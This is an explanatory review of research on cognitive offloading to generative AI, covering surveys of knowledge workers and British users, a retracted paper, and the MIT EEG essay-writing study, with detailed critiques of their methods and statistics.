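# Studies of cognitive offloading to generative AI, and their critics

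## What cognitive offloading is and how its costs can be tested

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task demands. A shopper who writes a list does not have to remember twelve items, and a shopkeeper who adds up a bill on a calculator does not have to carry digits. Most psychologists now use the definition from Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), which covers any physical action that changes the "information processing requirements" of a task and makes it less mentally demanding. This definition is wide enough to include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

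Generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request, extends the range of mental work people can hand over. Risko told TIME (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours". *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes search engines, which take over memory, and calculators, which take over computation, from generative AI, which can take over reasoning, synthesis and evaluation. A student solving a word problem with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to multiply and why, but one who pastes the problem into a chatbot does not. A student who asks for a finished essay also hands over the choice of argument and the wording.

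A public argument over whether this harms people developed in 2024 and 2025, largely around four studies. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, about times they had used generative AI at work. Michael Gerlich surveyed people in Britain and related their use of AI tools to their critical-thinking scores. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with or without AI and then tested them all without it.

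### Why offloading might do harm

Part of the case against offloading comes from industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered what happens when a machine runs a process and a human operator watches it, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target, when a practised one would bring it there smoothly. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retrieve most easily what they use often, and newcomers never build it up, because it grows only through use and feedback. Operators tend to have to take over when conditions are abnormal and call for unusual actions, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once worked them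 by hand, which their successors would not have.

*Ironies of Automation* makes an argument but does not measure how much skill people lose. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from a study of endoscopists, doctors who were searching the bowel for growths called adenomas. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they had to examine without the tool. Bainbridge's account predicts such a drop. But the researchers compared the two periods after the fact, and other things, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed.

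For memory, the usual reference is the "Google effect". Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported in *Science* in 2011 that people who expected to have later access to information recalled less of the information itself and more about where to find it. In one of their four experiments, participants answered hard or easy trivia questions and then indicated the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions they were slower on words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that not knowing an answer brings the internet to mind. A replication project led by Colin Camerer found no such effect in 2018. Sparrow objected that the project had repeated words and used outdated computer terms. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, redesigned the experiment to meet those objections, and the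 data from 89 participants still favoured "no effect" by about five to one.

That failure does not affect the memory result, which two later experiments reproduced. People remembered statements better when the computer had deleted them than when it had saved them. The difference appeared only when a practice round had shown participants that saving worked, so people may stop keeping a fact in memory only once they trust the place where they saved it.

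Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025), in *The cost of saving*, found a related harm to memory when people saved pictures. Students looked at artworks, photographed some and took screenshots of others, and later had to pick each work out from two lookalikes. They chose correctly 76% of the time for works they had only viewed, 63% for works they had photographed and 54% for works they had saved as screenshots. Guessing would give 33%. Taking a screenshot is simpler than taking a photograph but led to lower accuracy, so distraction by the device is unlikely to be the main cause.

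The overall size of the Google effect remains unclear. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. That average excludes unpublished studies and combines outcomes as different as physiological recordings and people's confidence in their own intelligence, so it is a poor measure of the effect on memory in particular. The effect also may not be specific to the internet. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the 2011 experiments did not involve going online, and that writing the statements in a notebook might have given similar results.

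People also remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who has to complete the pair "hot, c..." will tend to recall "cold" more reliably than someone who saw both words in print. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about problem-solving in *Designing Against Deskilling*. They write that lasting learning depends on effortful work, such as going through the steps of a solution oneself, and that a ready-made answer from an AI removes that work. They cite studies of older tutoring software in which learners who kept asking for hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less, although weaker learners may have been the ones who asked most.

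Good performance on a task can hide the harm offloading does to memory. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) summarizes three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, in which offloading improved performance on the task but worsened it on an unannounced memory test.

### Why offloading might help

People can attend to only a little at once, so handing part of a task to a tool frees attention for something else. In three laboratory experiments, saving one file before studying a new one improved people's memory for the new file, provided that the saving was reliable and the old file held enough material to interfere with that memory. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* extends the idea to AI: a chatbot that outlines a dense article can free a reader to compare its claims and check its assumptions.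 The reader may not do either, however.

Earlier tools have a fairly good record. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) of 79 and 54 classroom studies of calculators. Pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills improved with calculator use. According to the same paper, this record might not carry over to chatbots, because earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts.

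Philosophers have gone further and argued that tools can be part of thinking. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described two people on their way to a museum in New York, a case that *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks it up in a notebook he relies on. Clark and Chalmers held that both believe the museum is at that address, and that Otto's belief depends on the notebook much as Inga's depends on her brain.

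If they are right, taking away Otto's notebook before a memory test would remove part of his memory, and we would learn little from his score about how he manages in daily life. The same could be true of testing a worker without AI if they will always have it available. New Scientist reports that Clark regards such extension of the mind as neither good nor bad in itself, but is concerned that reliance on generative AI and other online services leaves people vulnerable if those services become unavailable. That is one reason to care about unassisted performance, or how well people do once the tool is gone. Education is another, since schools usually set exercises to change the student rather than to obtain the answers.

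### Effort, learning and general ability

Public debate tends to merge three questions: whether AI reduces the effort people put into a task, whether it reduces what they learn from the task, and whether it reduces their general ability over time. Each needs its own measurement, because a yes to one does not settle the others.

Suppose a student has a chatbot solve all ten algebra problems in a homework assignment and hands in ten correct answers. Those answers measure assisted performance, which is how well the student does with the tool, but they don't settle any of the three questions.

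To measure effort, a researcher would record how long students spent on each problem and how much working they did before asking for help, and compare this with students who had no chatbot. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, did something close to this using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The researchers detected no change among Grade 5 students, who are about ten years old. In a separate placement test, times fell only when students were unsupervised, which makes it unlikely that students had simply become quicker at word problems.

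Less effort does not always mean less learning, since a student who has already mastered the algebra may lose nothing by skipping the exercise. To test whether learning suffered, the researcher would set fresh problems of the same kind, without the chatbot and preferably some days later, and compare the scores with those of students who started at the same level and worked through the ten problems themselves. Rismanchian and colleagues found that on supervised test questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 60% of students used to get a question right, a fall of that size would reduce the figure to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise (the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%), and the researchers inferred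 AI use from the type of problem and the timing, without observing which students had used a chatbot.

General ability is much harder to test. Cash and colleagues separate skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention. A poor score on the algebra test would show a missing skill. To show a decline in basic ability, a researcher would need to test people on tasks without algebra before and after months or years of heavy chatbot use, and compare them with people who had used chatbots little or not at all. Cash and colleagues doubt that such a study would find much change. People who train on mental exercises get better at those exercises and little else, so basic abilities seem hard to change in either direction. But they note that schooling is associated with modest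 changes in these abilities, and they leave open what effect decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might have.

The homework example also shows how offloading differs from over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. If the chatbot makes a mistake in problem seven and the student copies it, that is over-reliance. On the other nine problems, the student offloaded the work to a tool that was right, and may still have learned nothing. Maier and colleagues observe that much of the research on how people rely on AI deals with advice that may be wrong. A more accurate chatbot would help with over-reliance, but it would not help the student learn from the nine problems it already answered correctly.

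Cash and colleagues also expect the effects to differ depending on whether the student submits the chatbot's answer unread, studies its solution, requests an explanation or asks only for a hint on how to begin. A study that records only whether people "use AI" does not distinguish between these uses.

### What each kind of study can show

A one-time survey reaches many people cheaply. It can show how common a habit is and whether it is correlated with something else, such as whether people who use AI more report less critical thinking. But it cannot establish cause, because people who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more often, or a third factor such as age may affect both. Surveys also depend heavily on self-report, meaning what people say about their own behaviour and thinking. Rismanchian and colleagues note that large surveys found little or no change in how many high-school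 students admitted to dishonest use of AI, and suggest that students may be reluctant to admit it or unsure what counts as dishonest. The studies by Lee and colleagues and by Gerlich both rely on one-time surveys.

A small laboratory comparison allows much closer measurement, such as of brain activity or the time spent on each step. If the researchers assign people to conditions at random, it can also provide evidence about cause. But these studies usually have low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two separate groups, which psychologists call a medium effect, a study needs about 64 people in each group. With ten in each, the chance is below one in five. Shen and Tamkin tested 52 developers and found that those who had learned an unfamiliar code library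 with AI help scored lower on a comprehension quiz. Another experiment on programmers, with 21 participants, found no major difference. This second result is weak evidence that AI help does no harm, because such a small study could easily have missed a real effect.

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets which condition. With enough participants, the groups start out alike apart from small accidental differences, so researchers can attribute a later gap to the condition. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions online, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request, and then tested everyone without it. Some participants, chosen at random, saw messages between problems about how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised the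 odds of success on the test by about half. Random assignment supports attributing the gain to the messages, but it is less certain how much of it came from asking for fewer answers, because participants decided for themselves when to ask.

A trial's results also apply only to the tool, people and period it covered. An experiment on one practice session, for example, can measure what people learned from that session. To test the effect on general ability in the same way, researchers would have to assign people to use AI or go without it for years, and few people would agree to that. Evidence on long-term effects will probably have to come from following people who chose for themselves whether to use AI, which makes it harder to tell whether AI caused any differences between them.

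## Two surveys: knowledge workers and the British public

### What knowledge workers reported

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people to each describe three tasks they had done with AI. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only those who said they used generative AI at work at least once a week. After removing vague or duplicate answers, they had 936 examples. Almost all the participants used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35.

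For each task, participants were asked whether they had thought critically, yes or no. They said yes for 555 of the 936 tasks, or 59%. The researchers had first shown them examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, and participants took the term broadly. A teacher who had asked for a picture about hand washing noticed that it lacked soap dispensers and changed her prompt. A nurse compared a ChatGPT-written pamphlet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Both count as a yes, so the 59% includes quick second looks as well as real verification.

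Participants also explained why they had not thought critically. Of the 319, 83 said they trusted or relied on the AI, 55 thought the task trivial and 44 were short of time. A sales representative with a daily quota said there was little time to ponder the results. Another 58 described trouble judging the output, for example because they did not know the subject well enough.

The best-known result concerns confidence. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Lee and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which relates several factors at once to the odds of a yes answer, and accounted for each person having supplied several tasks.

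The coefficient for confidence in the AI was −0.69. Because coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms, this means each extra point of confidence roughly halved the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would lower the chance to about 43%. Each extra point of self-confidence raised the odds by about 30% (coefficient +0.26), and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output raised them by about 36% (+0.31). People with a stronger general habit of reflecting on their work also reported critical thinking more often. General trust in AI had no detectable link with reporting critical thinking once the model included confidence on the particular task.

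Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation". Confidence in the AI may make people careless, but it may also reflect the task. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix the grammar of a short passage has good reason to be confident and little to think about. The researchers accounted for whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, but not for its difficulty or stakes. They also did not check whether the AI's output was right, so the survey cannot show how often confident users accepted errors, although the paper lists "encouraging over-reliance on AI" among its findings.

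### Less effort, and effort of a different kind

To measure effort, the researchers used Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals into six levels: knowledge (recalling facts), comprehension (organising and summarising ideas), application (using knowledge to solve a problem), analysis (breaking a problem down), synthesis (putting ideas together) and evaluation (judging quality). For each task, participants said whether each activity had taken less or more effort than without AI, or marked it as irrelevant. The last column of the table comes from a second set of regressions, in which effort runs from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

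| Activity | Less effort | About the same | More effort | Change in effort per point of confidence in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72% | 24% | 4% | −0.11 |
| Comprehension | 79% | 16% | 5% | −0.13 |
| Application | 69% | 26% | 5% | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Analysis | 72% | 24% | 4% | −0.15 |
| Synthesis | 76% | 19% | 5% | −0.12 |
| Evaluation | 55% | 29% | 16% | −0.23 |

Evaluation took more effort with AI in about one case in six, compared with about one in twenty for the other activities. Effort on evaluation also had the strongest link with confidence in the AI, but the difference in effort between the lowest and highest confidence levels was still slightly less than one step on the scale.

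The written answers help explain the pattern. Participants spent less time gathering information but had to verify what the AI gave them. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said it tended to invent material to support whatever point he was making, and that checking it by hand took valuable time. Participants also spent less time solving problems and more time fitting the AI's solution to their own work, and one programmer concluded that this took more effort than writing the code himself. Lee and colleagues describe a shift in larger tasks from doing the work to "stewardship", in which the worker directs the AI, judges the result and remains accountable for it.

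Regular users of AI in the survey felt that it lowered their effort, but how much less they thought is harder to say. Lee and colleagues point out that a person may report less effort because the AI supported the same amount of thinking, because the AI took the thinking over, or because the person thought less. Participants also sometimes confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, especially when they liked the AI's answer. Nobody did the same task with and without AI, so participants relied on memory or imagination to compare the two.

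The researchers list other limits. People's confidence in their ability may not match their skill. The survey was in English only, and its participants were younger and more comfortable with technology than knowledge workers in general. The tools also keep changing.

The phrase "atrophied and unprepared", which press reports presented as a finding of the survey, comes from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. Their survey could not show atrophy because it did not test anyone's ability and had no comparison group of non-users. The misreading also appears in research papers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites both this survey and Gerlich's as research on "deskilling", but neither measured a loss of skill.

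### Gerlich's survey in Britain

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, reported that people who used AI tools more had weaker critical-thinking skills, and that cognitive offloading explained much of the link. The study was based on a 23-question survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviews with 50 of them.

The sample does not resemble the British public. Gerlich recruited participants through social media, and 48% had a doctorate and another 27% had a master's degree. Gerlich justified the sample size with a standard formula, which requires 384 people to estimate a percentage to within five points. But that formula assumes a random sample, and recruiting more volunteers does not make a sample more representative.

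Gerlich reported three main correlations: +0.72 between AI use and offloading, −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking, and −0.75 between offloading and critical thinking. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. These are very strong correlations for survey answers about everyday habits.

A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the link between AI use and critical thinking ran through offloading. Each extra unit of AI use was associated with a critical-thinking score 0.42 lower. Offloading accounted for 0.25 of this difference, or about 60%, and the remaining 0.17 did not run through offloading.

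Gerlich collected all the answers at one time and assumed that AI use leads to offloading, which leads to weaker thinking. The chain could also run backwards, from weaker thinking to offloading to AI use. In a mediation analysis based on the three correlations above, offloading accounts for about 57% of the link between AI use and weaker thinking in Gerlich's order, and about 53% in the reverse order. These results are so similar that they don't show which order is correct.

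Age may explain part of the correlation. Gerlich found that participants aged 17 to 25 used AI more and had lower critical-thinking scores than older participants. The paper describes its main regression as controlling for demographic variables, but education is the only one listed among the predictors. Comparing heavy and light users of the same age would be more informative.

### What the questionnaire measured

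Gerlich describes the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test in which people work through realistic problems, and writes as if the scores came from tests of that kind. But the questionnaire in the paper's appendix contains no such problems. Its critical-thinking section has eight self-ratings, including how often participants evaluate their sources, how often they reflect on their own biases, and how confident they are that they can tell fake news from real news.

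Answers like these may differ widely from actual skill. Someone who regularly falls for fake news can still be very confident of spotting it, while someone who has learned how easily bias affects judgement may give a modest rating. People also know which answer sounds better, and those with long academic training may feel especially obliged to say that they compare sources. Since each person rates their AI use, offloading and critical thinking in one sitting, seeing themselves as generally careful or dependent on technology can affect all three scores and strengthen the correlations between them.

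Four of the eight items are specifically about AI output, including one on how often the participant questions the motives behind information from AI tools. It is unclear how someone who rarely uses AI should answer these items. A low score on them might reflect trust in AI, lack of experience with it or weak critical thinking.

The measures of AI use and offloading are also broader than the headline suggests. The examples of "AI tools" are virtual assistants and the recommendation algorithms that suggest films or products, and no question mentions chatbots or generative AI. The five offloading questions cover search engines, smartphones and digital devices. One is whether technology has made finding information faster and more convenient, which a person could agree with while offloading very little. A high correlation between "AI use" and "offloading" may therefore mean mainly that people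 who use one kind of digital technology a lot also use others.

Pookins raised similar objections in a newsletter post in February 2026. According to a summary by the University of Maine at Presque Isle, Pookins argued that the sample is unrepresentative, that the survey measures participants' beliefs about themselves instead of their performance, and that many items meant to measure different things are nearly the same. The appendix supports the last point. One question in the AI-use section asks whether participants cross-check AI information with other sources, and one in the critical-thinking section asks whether they compare multiple sources before forming an opinion based on AI recommendations.

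In the interviews, several participants worried that they were losing the ability to think things through. These worries are also self-reports, and Gerlich did not test whether the participants were right.

### Contradictions in the paper's tables

Even as a study of self-ratings, the paper is inconsistent. It reports the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.68 in a summary table but −0.49 in the full correlation matrix just before it. Both figures describe the same 666 people, so chance differences between samples cannot explain the gap. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 46% for the first figure and 24% for the second.

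The smaller figure may refer to a single question. Gerlich's text gives −0.494 as the correlation between AI use and evaluating sources, which is one of the eight items. The main regression also supports this reading. With AI use and seven other predictors, it explains 24.4% of the variation in critical thinking, but it would have to explain at least 46% if AI use alone had a correlation of −0.68 with the outcome. If this reading is correct, some of the results labelled "critical thinking" are only about how often people say they evaluate their sources.

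The mediation analysis fits neither figure. Its total effect is about five times its standard error, which in a sample of 666 corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.20. Adjusting for other variables could explain the difference, but Gerlich mentions no adjustment.

Gerlich also used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 37% of the variation in critical-thinking scores. Such models can fit accidental features of the data, and under cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the sample and tests it on the rest, the figure fell to 11.8%. A further test indicated that this was better than chance, so the answers contain some pattern. But the model predicts new people's scores poorly, although Gerlich presents the cross-validation as support for its reliability.

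The largest contradiction concerns education and "deep thinking", which was measured by a single question about how often people do things such as reading books, solving puzzles or debating. Gerlich tested the relationship in two ways. The first, an analysis of variance, divides the total variation in the answers into a part associated with education and a remainder. Education accounts for 1,053.7 units out of about 1,219, or 86%, which would mean someone's level of education almost determines how often they report reading or debating. The second, a Kruskal–Wallis test, does a similar job using the rank order of the answers. Its result was 14.26, and dividing by 665 (the number of participants minus one) gives the share of variation in the ranks associated with education, about 2%. The two methods need not agree exactly, but ordinary differences between them don't explain a gap this large.

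Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), published that September, fixed one error in the original paper, which had printed the same table for both critical thinking and deep thinking. It supplied a new table for deep thinking and stated that the scientific conclusions were unaffected.

However, the new table has the same figures, apart from rounding, for education, gender and the unexplained remainder as the critical-thinking table. Two different outcomes would not give identical results, so at least one of the tables is probably still wrong. The critical-thinking table also has no row for AI use, although the text cites the table as evidence that AI use matters.

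Other details also conflict. Gerlich reports comparisons with a group that had only secondary education and quotes two interviewees described as high-school graduates, but the breakdown of the 666 participants includes nobody below "some college". Deep thinking correlates positively with critical thinking (+0.35) but has a negative coefficient in the regression (−0.36). A sign can reverse this way when predictors are correlated, but Gerlich describes the regression result as positive in one paragraph and negative in another.

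The published relationships between AI use and critical thinking are all negative, so a reanalysis may well show a negative relationship too, but its size is unknown. According to the paper, the data are available on reasonable request, and anyone who obtained them could check which figures are right.

### A retracted survey

In April 2026, the American Psychological Association's journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a larger survey, of 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada, on how AI use affects confidence in work tasks. The paper was by Sarah Baldeo, the head of an AI consulting firm. Sandra Grinschgl, Ian Hussey and Malte Elson of the University of Bern soon challenged it. They found bars in a chart that did not match their labels and results that appeared mathematically impossible, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of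 generative AI*. Hussey added that the title referred to executive function and cognitive harm, which Baldeo had not measured. Baldeo said a rendering error had caused the chart problem, later supplied proof of ethics approval, and replied that the paper made no claim of cognitive decline. The journal has since retracted the paper because Baldeo refused to share the data with the editors, according to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026).

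## The MIT essay-writing study "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

Whereas the two surveys asked people about their own thinking, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays and then tested what they remembered of their essays. The paper introduced the term "cognitive debt" for a mental disadvantage that the researchers think builds up when an AI does the work. The team, based mainly at the MIT Media Lab, posted the paper online on 10 June 2025, before peer review. A week later, Chow (2025) wrote in TIME that the study had "returned some concerning results" about critical thinking.

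### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 60 adults from five universities around Boston. Of these, 55 completed the three required sessions, and the analysis covers 54, aged 18 to 39, in three groups of 18. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, while balancing age and gender. One group could use only ChatGPT (GPT-4o), one could use any website but no AI, and one had no tools.

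In each session participants picked one of three essay prompts from the SAT, a US college admission test, and had 20 minutes to write. One prompt was "Is having too many choices a problem?" Afterwards an interviewer asked them to quote a sentence from their essay without looking, and to say how much of the essay was their own work. Two English teachers and an AI program marked the essays. The teachers did not know the groups existed.

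After these sessions, 18 people came back for an optional fourth. The researchers switched their conditions without warning. Nine people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and nine who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. Everyone wrote on a topic they had already chosen in an earlier session. The search group had no fourth session.

### What "connectivity" means

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltage changes on the scalp caused by the combined activity of many nerve cells. The headset had 32 electrodes, each taking 500 readings a second. The researchers split the signals into frequency bands, including delta (up to 4 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30). Earlier research links theta to working memory load and alpha to attention directed inward.

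For each pair of electrodes, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts the current readings from recent ones:

X(t) = A₁X(t−1) + A₂X(t−2) + … + AₚX(t−p) + E(t)

X(t) stands for the readings at time t, the A terms are weights on earlier readings, and E(t) is the part the equation doesn't predict. If earlier readings at one electrode help to predict the next readings at another, the pair gets a high score in that direction. The equation usually went back about five readings, or a hundredth of a second. The researchers calculated the score for each frequency band, multiplied it by a measure of how closely the two signals move together, and called the result connectivity.

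Connectivity here means a statistical link between two signals. It does not show how the brain is wired or how able a person is. In a commentary on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that low connectivity may reflect not only less thinking but also a change of strategy, shifts in attention or weaker motivation.

Kosmyna and colleagues also interpret connectivity in more than one way. They suggested that it fell over three sessions in the ChatGPT group because practice had made the brain more efficient. But they described former ChatGPT users' lower connectivity in session 4, compared with practised unaided writers, as under-engagement. They also cite earlier research that linked strong delta and theta coupling in some regions to poor writing.

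### Differences in brain activity

Brain connectivity was generally higher during writing without tools than during writing with ChatGPT. Among the links that differed significantly, 79 in the alpha band were stronger without tools and 42 were stronger with ChatGPT. The counts were 65 and 29 for theta, and 78 and 31 for delta. One link, from the left parietal to the right temporal region, had an average alpha score of 0.053 without tools and 0.009 with ChatGPT.

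The paper also states that connectivity "systematically scaled down with the amount of external support", with the search group in the middle. It reports total connectivity 34% to 48% lower in the search group than in the no-tools group, and up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group. But the direct comparison of ChatGPT with search does not fit that ranking. The two groups' alpha totals were almost equal (0.891 with ChatGPT, 0.901 with search), and ChatGPT users had the higher theta total (0.920 against 0.826). Stanković and colleagues add that a count of significant links in the beta band is higher for ChatGPT than for no tools.

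The paper also contradicts itself on theta. It counts 29 links for the ChatGPT group, then states that no theta link was stronger in that group than in the no-tools group.

The results for the slowest brain waves deserve less confidence than those for the other bands. The researchers analysed the signals in one-second windows, but a wave in the lowest band they report, 0.2 to 0.83 cycles a second, takes 1.2 to 5 seconds to complete.

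### Many tests and few people

Thirty-two electrodes form 1,024 ordered pairs, or 992 if no electrode is paired with itself. Kosmyna and colleagues report running up to 1,000 analyses of variance "each", apparently meaning for each comparison. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 1,000 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 significant results even if none of the differences were real.

The researchers say they corrected for false positives "when multiple comparisons were involved". Their method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Stanković and colleagues object that the paper does not make clear which tests the researchers corrected, what rate they allowed, or how they chose the 1,000 analyses.

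This matters more for some results than for others. The ChatGPT and no-tools groups differed on 121 alpha links, well above the 50 that chance would produce on average. The search and no-tools groups differed on only 26 theta links, 22 delta links and 18 beta links. If the researchers corrected every test, most of these differences are probably real, but if they did not, there are fewer than chance alone would produce on average. All but one of the 22 delta links were stronger without tools, which hints at a real difference. However, neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same signal, so false alarms also tend to cluster and point the same way.

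The sample is also small. According to Stanković and colleagues, a study with three groups and four sessions needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, the same formula gives about 100 people. With the study's 54 participants, the chance is roughly one in two. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the size of the significant differences they find, because only large estimates reach significance. Some of the paper's single-topic comparisons use only two to four essays per group.

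Kosmyna and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, and that it came from a few neighbouring universities. They call for larger and more varied studies.

### Memory, ownership and essay quality

The interviews provide clearer evidence than the EEG. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group correctly quoted a sentence from their essay, and how many considered it entirely their own.

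| Measure and group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct quotation, ChatGPT | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Correct quotation, search engine | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Correct quotation, no tools | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Full ownership, ChatGPT | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Full ownership, search engine | 6 | 14 | 17 |
| Full ownership, no tools | 16 | 17 | 18 |

In session 1, nobody in the ChatGPT group could quote their essay correctly. A gap of 0 to 16 is far too large to be due to chance, even with groups this small. It also fits the earlier finding that people remember best what they produce themselves.

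By session 2, participants knew they would be asked to quote from their essays, and most ChatGPT users could do so correctly. Compared with the no-tools group, the ChatGPT group had two fewer people who could in session 2 and four fewer in session 3. These differences could easily be due to chance. The paper describes correct quoting in the ChatGPT group as "universally low", but a better summary is that ChatGPT users did not remember the wording of their essays until they expected to be asked about it.

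The search group quoted about as well as the no-tools group in every session. Stanković and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the idea that handing more work to a tool builds up more cognitive debt, because searchers also used a tool and showed no impairment. One possible answer is that searchers looked up ideas but still composed most of their sentences. If so, the harm to memory would come from having a tool write the text rather than from using a tool at all.

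Quoting a sentence is also a narrow test of learning, because a student can forget the exact wording of an essay and still understand its argument. The interviewers asked participants to summarise their main points, which would have been a better test, but Stanković and colleagues note that the paper does not report the results. They also suggest that ChatGPT's sentences may be harder to memorise because they are more complex, and participants in the ChatGPT group complained about long sentences.

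The ownership answers are harder to interpret. Stanković and colleagues observe that someone who says half an essay is theirs may simply be describing who wrote it, so the answer does not necessarily show a weaker sense of control. In session 1, fewer search-engine users than ChatGPT users claimed full ownership, although three ChatGPT users claimed none.

The essay scores do not support the paper's statement that ChatGPT users did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring". The teachers called essays that seemed obviously AI-written "soulless" and marked them down for content and uniqueness, but gave them higher marks for language, structure and accuracy. On the prompt about having too many choices, both the teachers and the AI marker rated content highly in ChatGPT users' essays and poorly in unaided ones.

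The ChatGPT users' essays on a given topic resembled one another more than the other groups' essays did. But when the researchers compared all the essays with one written entirely by an AI, the unaided essays were about as close to it as the ChatGPT users' essays. The essays by people who used a search engine differed from it most.

### Session 4 and cognitive debt

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* traces the debt metaphor to Ward Cunningham, who used it in 1992 for software that a company ships early but that causes trouble later. In Kosmyna and colleagues' version, people save mental effort now but later think less critically, are less creative and are easier to manipulate. Their study did not test whether people became easier to manipulate. The argument for a lasting effect depends on session 4, which had nine people in each condition.

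When the former ChatGPT users wrote without tools, their alpha and beta connectivity was lower than the no-tools group's had been by its third session. The researchers took this as a sign that using ChatGPT had left them less engaged. But this was their first unaided essay in the study, and their connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's had been on its first essay, in session 1.

Comparing the session 4 recordings with those from session 1 would not be fair either, because several things changed at once. One participant used ChatGPT in session 1 to write about having too many choices, then wrote on the same topic without it in session 4. Any difference between the two recordings could come from losing ChatGPT, from having thought about the question before, or from being used to the headset and the time limit. Separating these effects would require a group that returned to an old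 topic with the same tool, as Stanković and colleagues recommend. The 18 participants in session 4 had also volunteered to come back, and may differ from the 36 who did not take part.

All nine people who had written without tools recognised all three of their earlier prompts, but only three of the nine who had used ChatGPT did. Someone who remembers little of an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote has less to draw on when rewriting it, even if their ability to write is unchanged. An article on the physician Peter Attia's website argues that a test of lasting harm needed an entirely new assignment.

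The nine people who switched to ChatGPT had higher total connectivity than the ChatGPT group had shown in any earlier session. Their theta-band total was 1.087, compared with 0.394 for the ChatGPT group in session 1. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that learners may benefit from working unaided first and adding AI later. The result fits that advice, but the repeated topic and the novelty of the tool could also explain it.

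The quoting results from session 4 would be the most direct evidence of cognitive debt, but the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other. According to the results section, only one of the nine people who used ChatGPT in that session quoted correctly, compared with seven of the nine who wrote without tools. The discussion section swaps the groups, attributing the single correct quotation to the former ChatGPT users who were now writing without tools.

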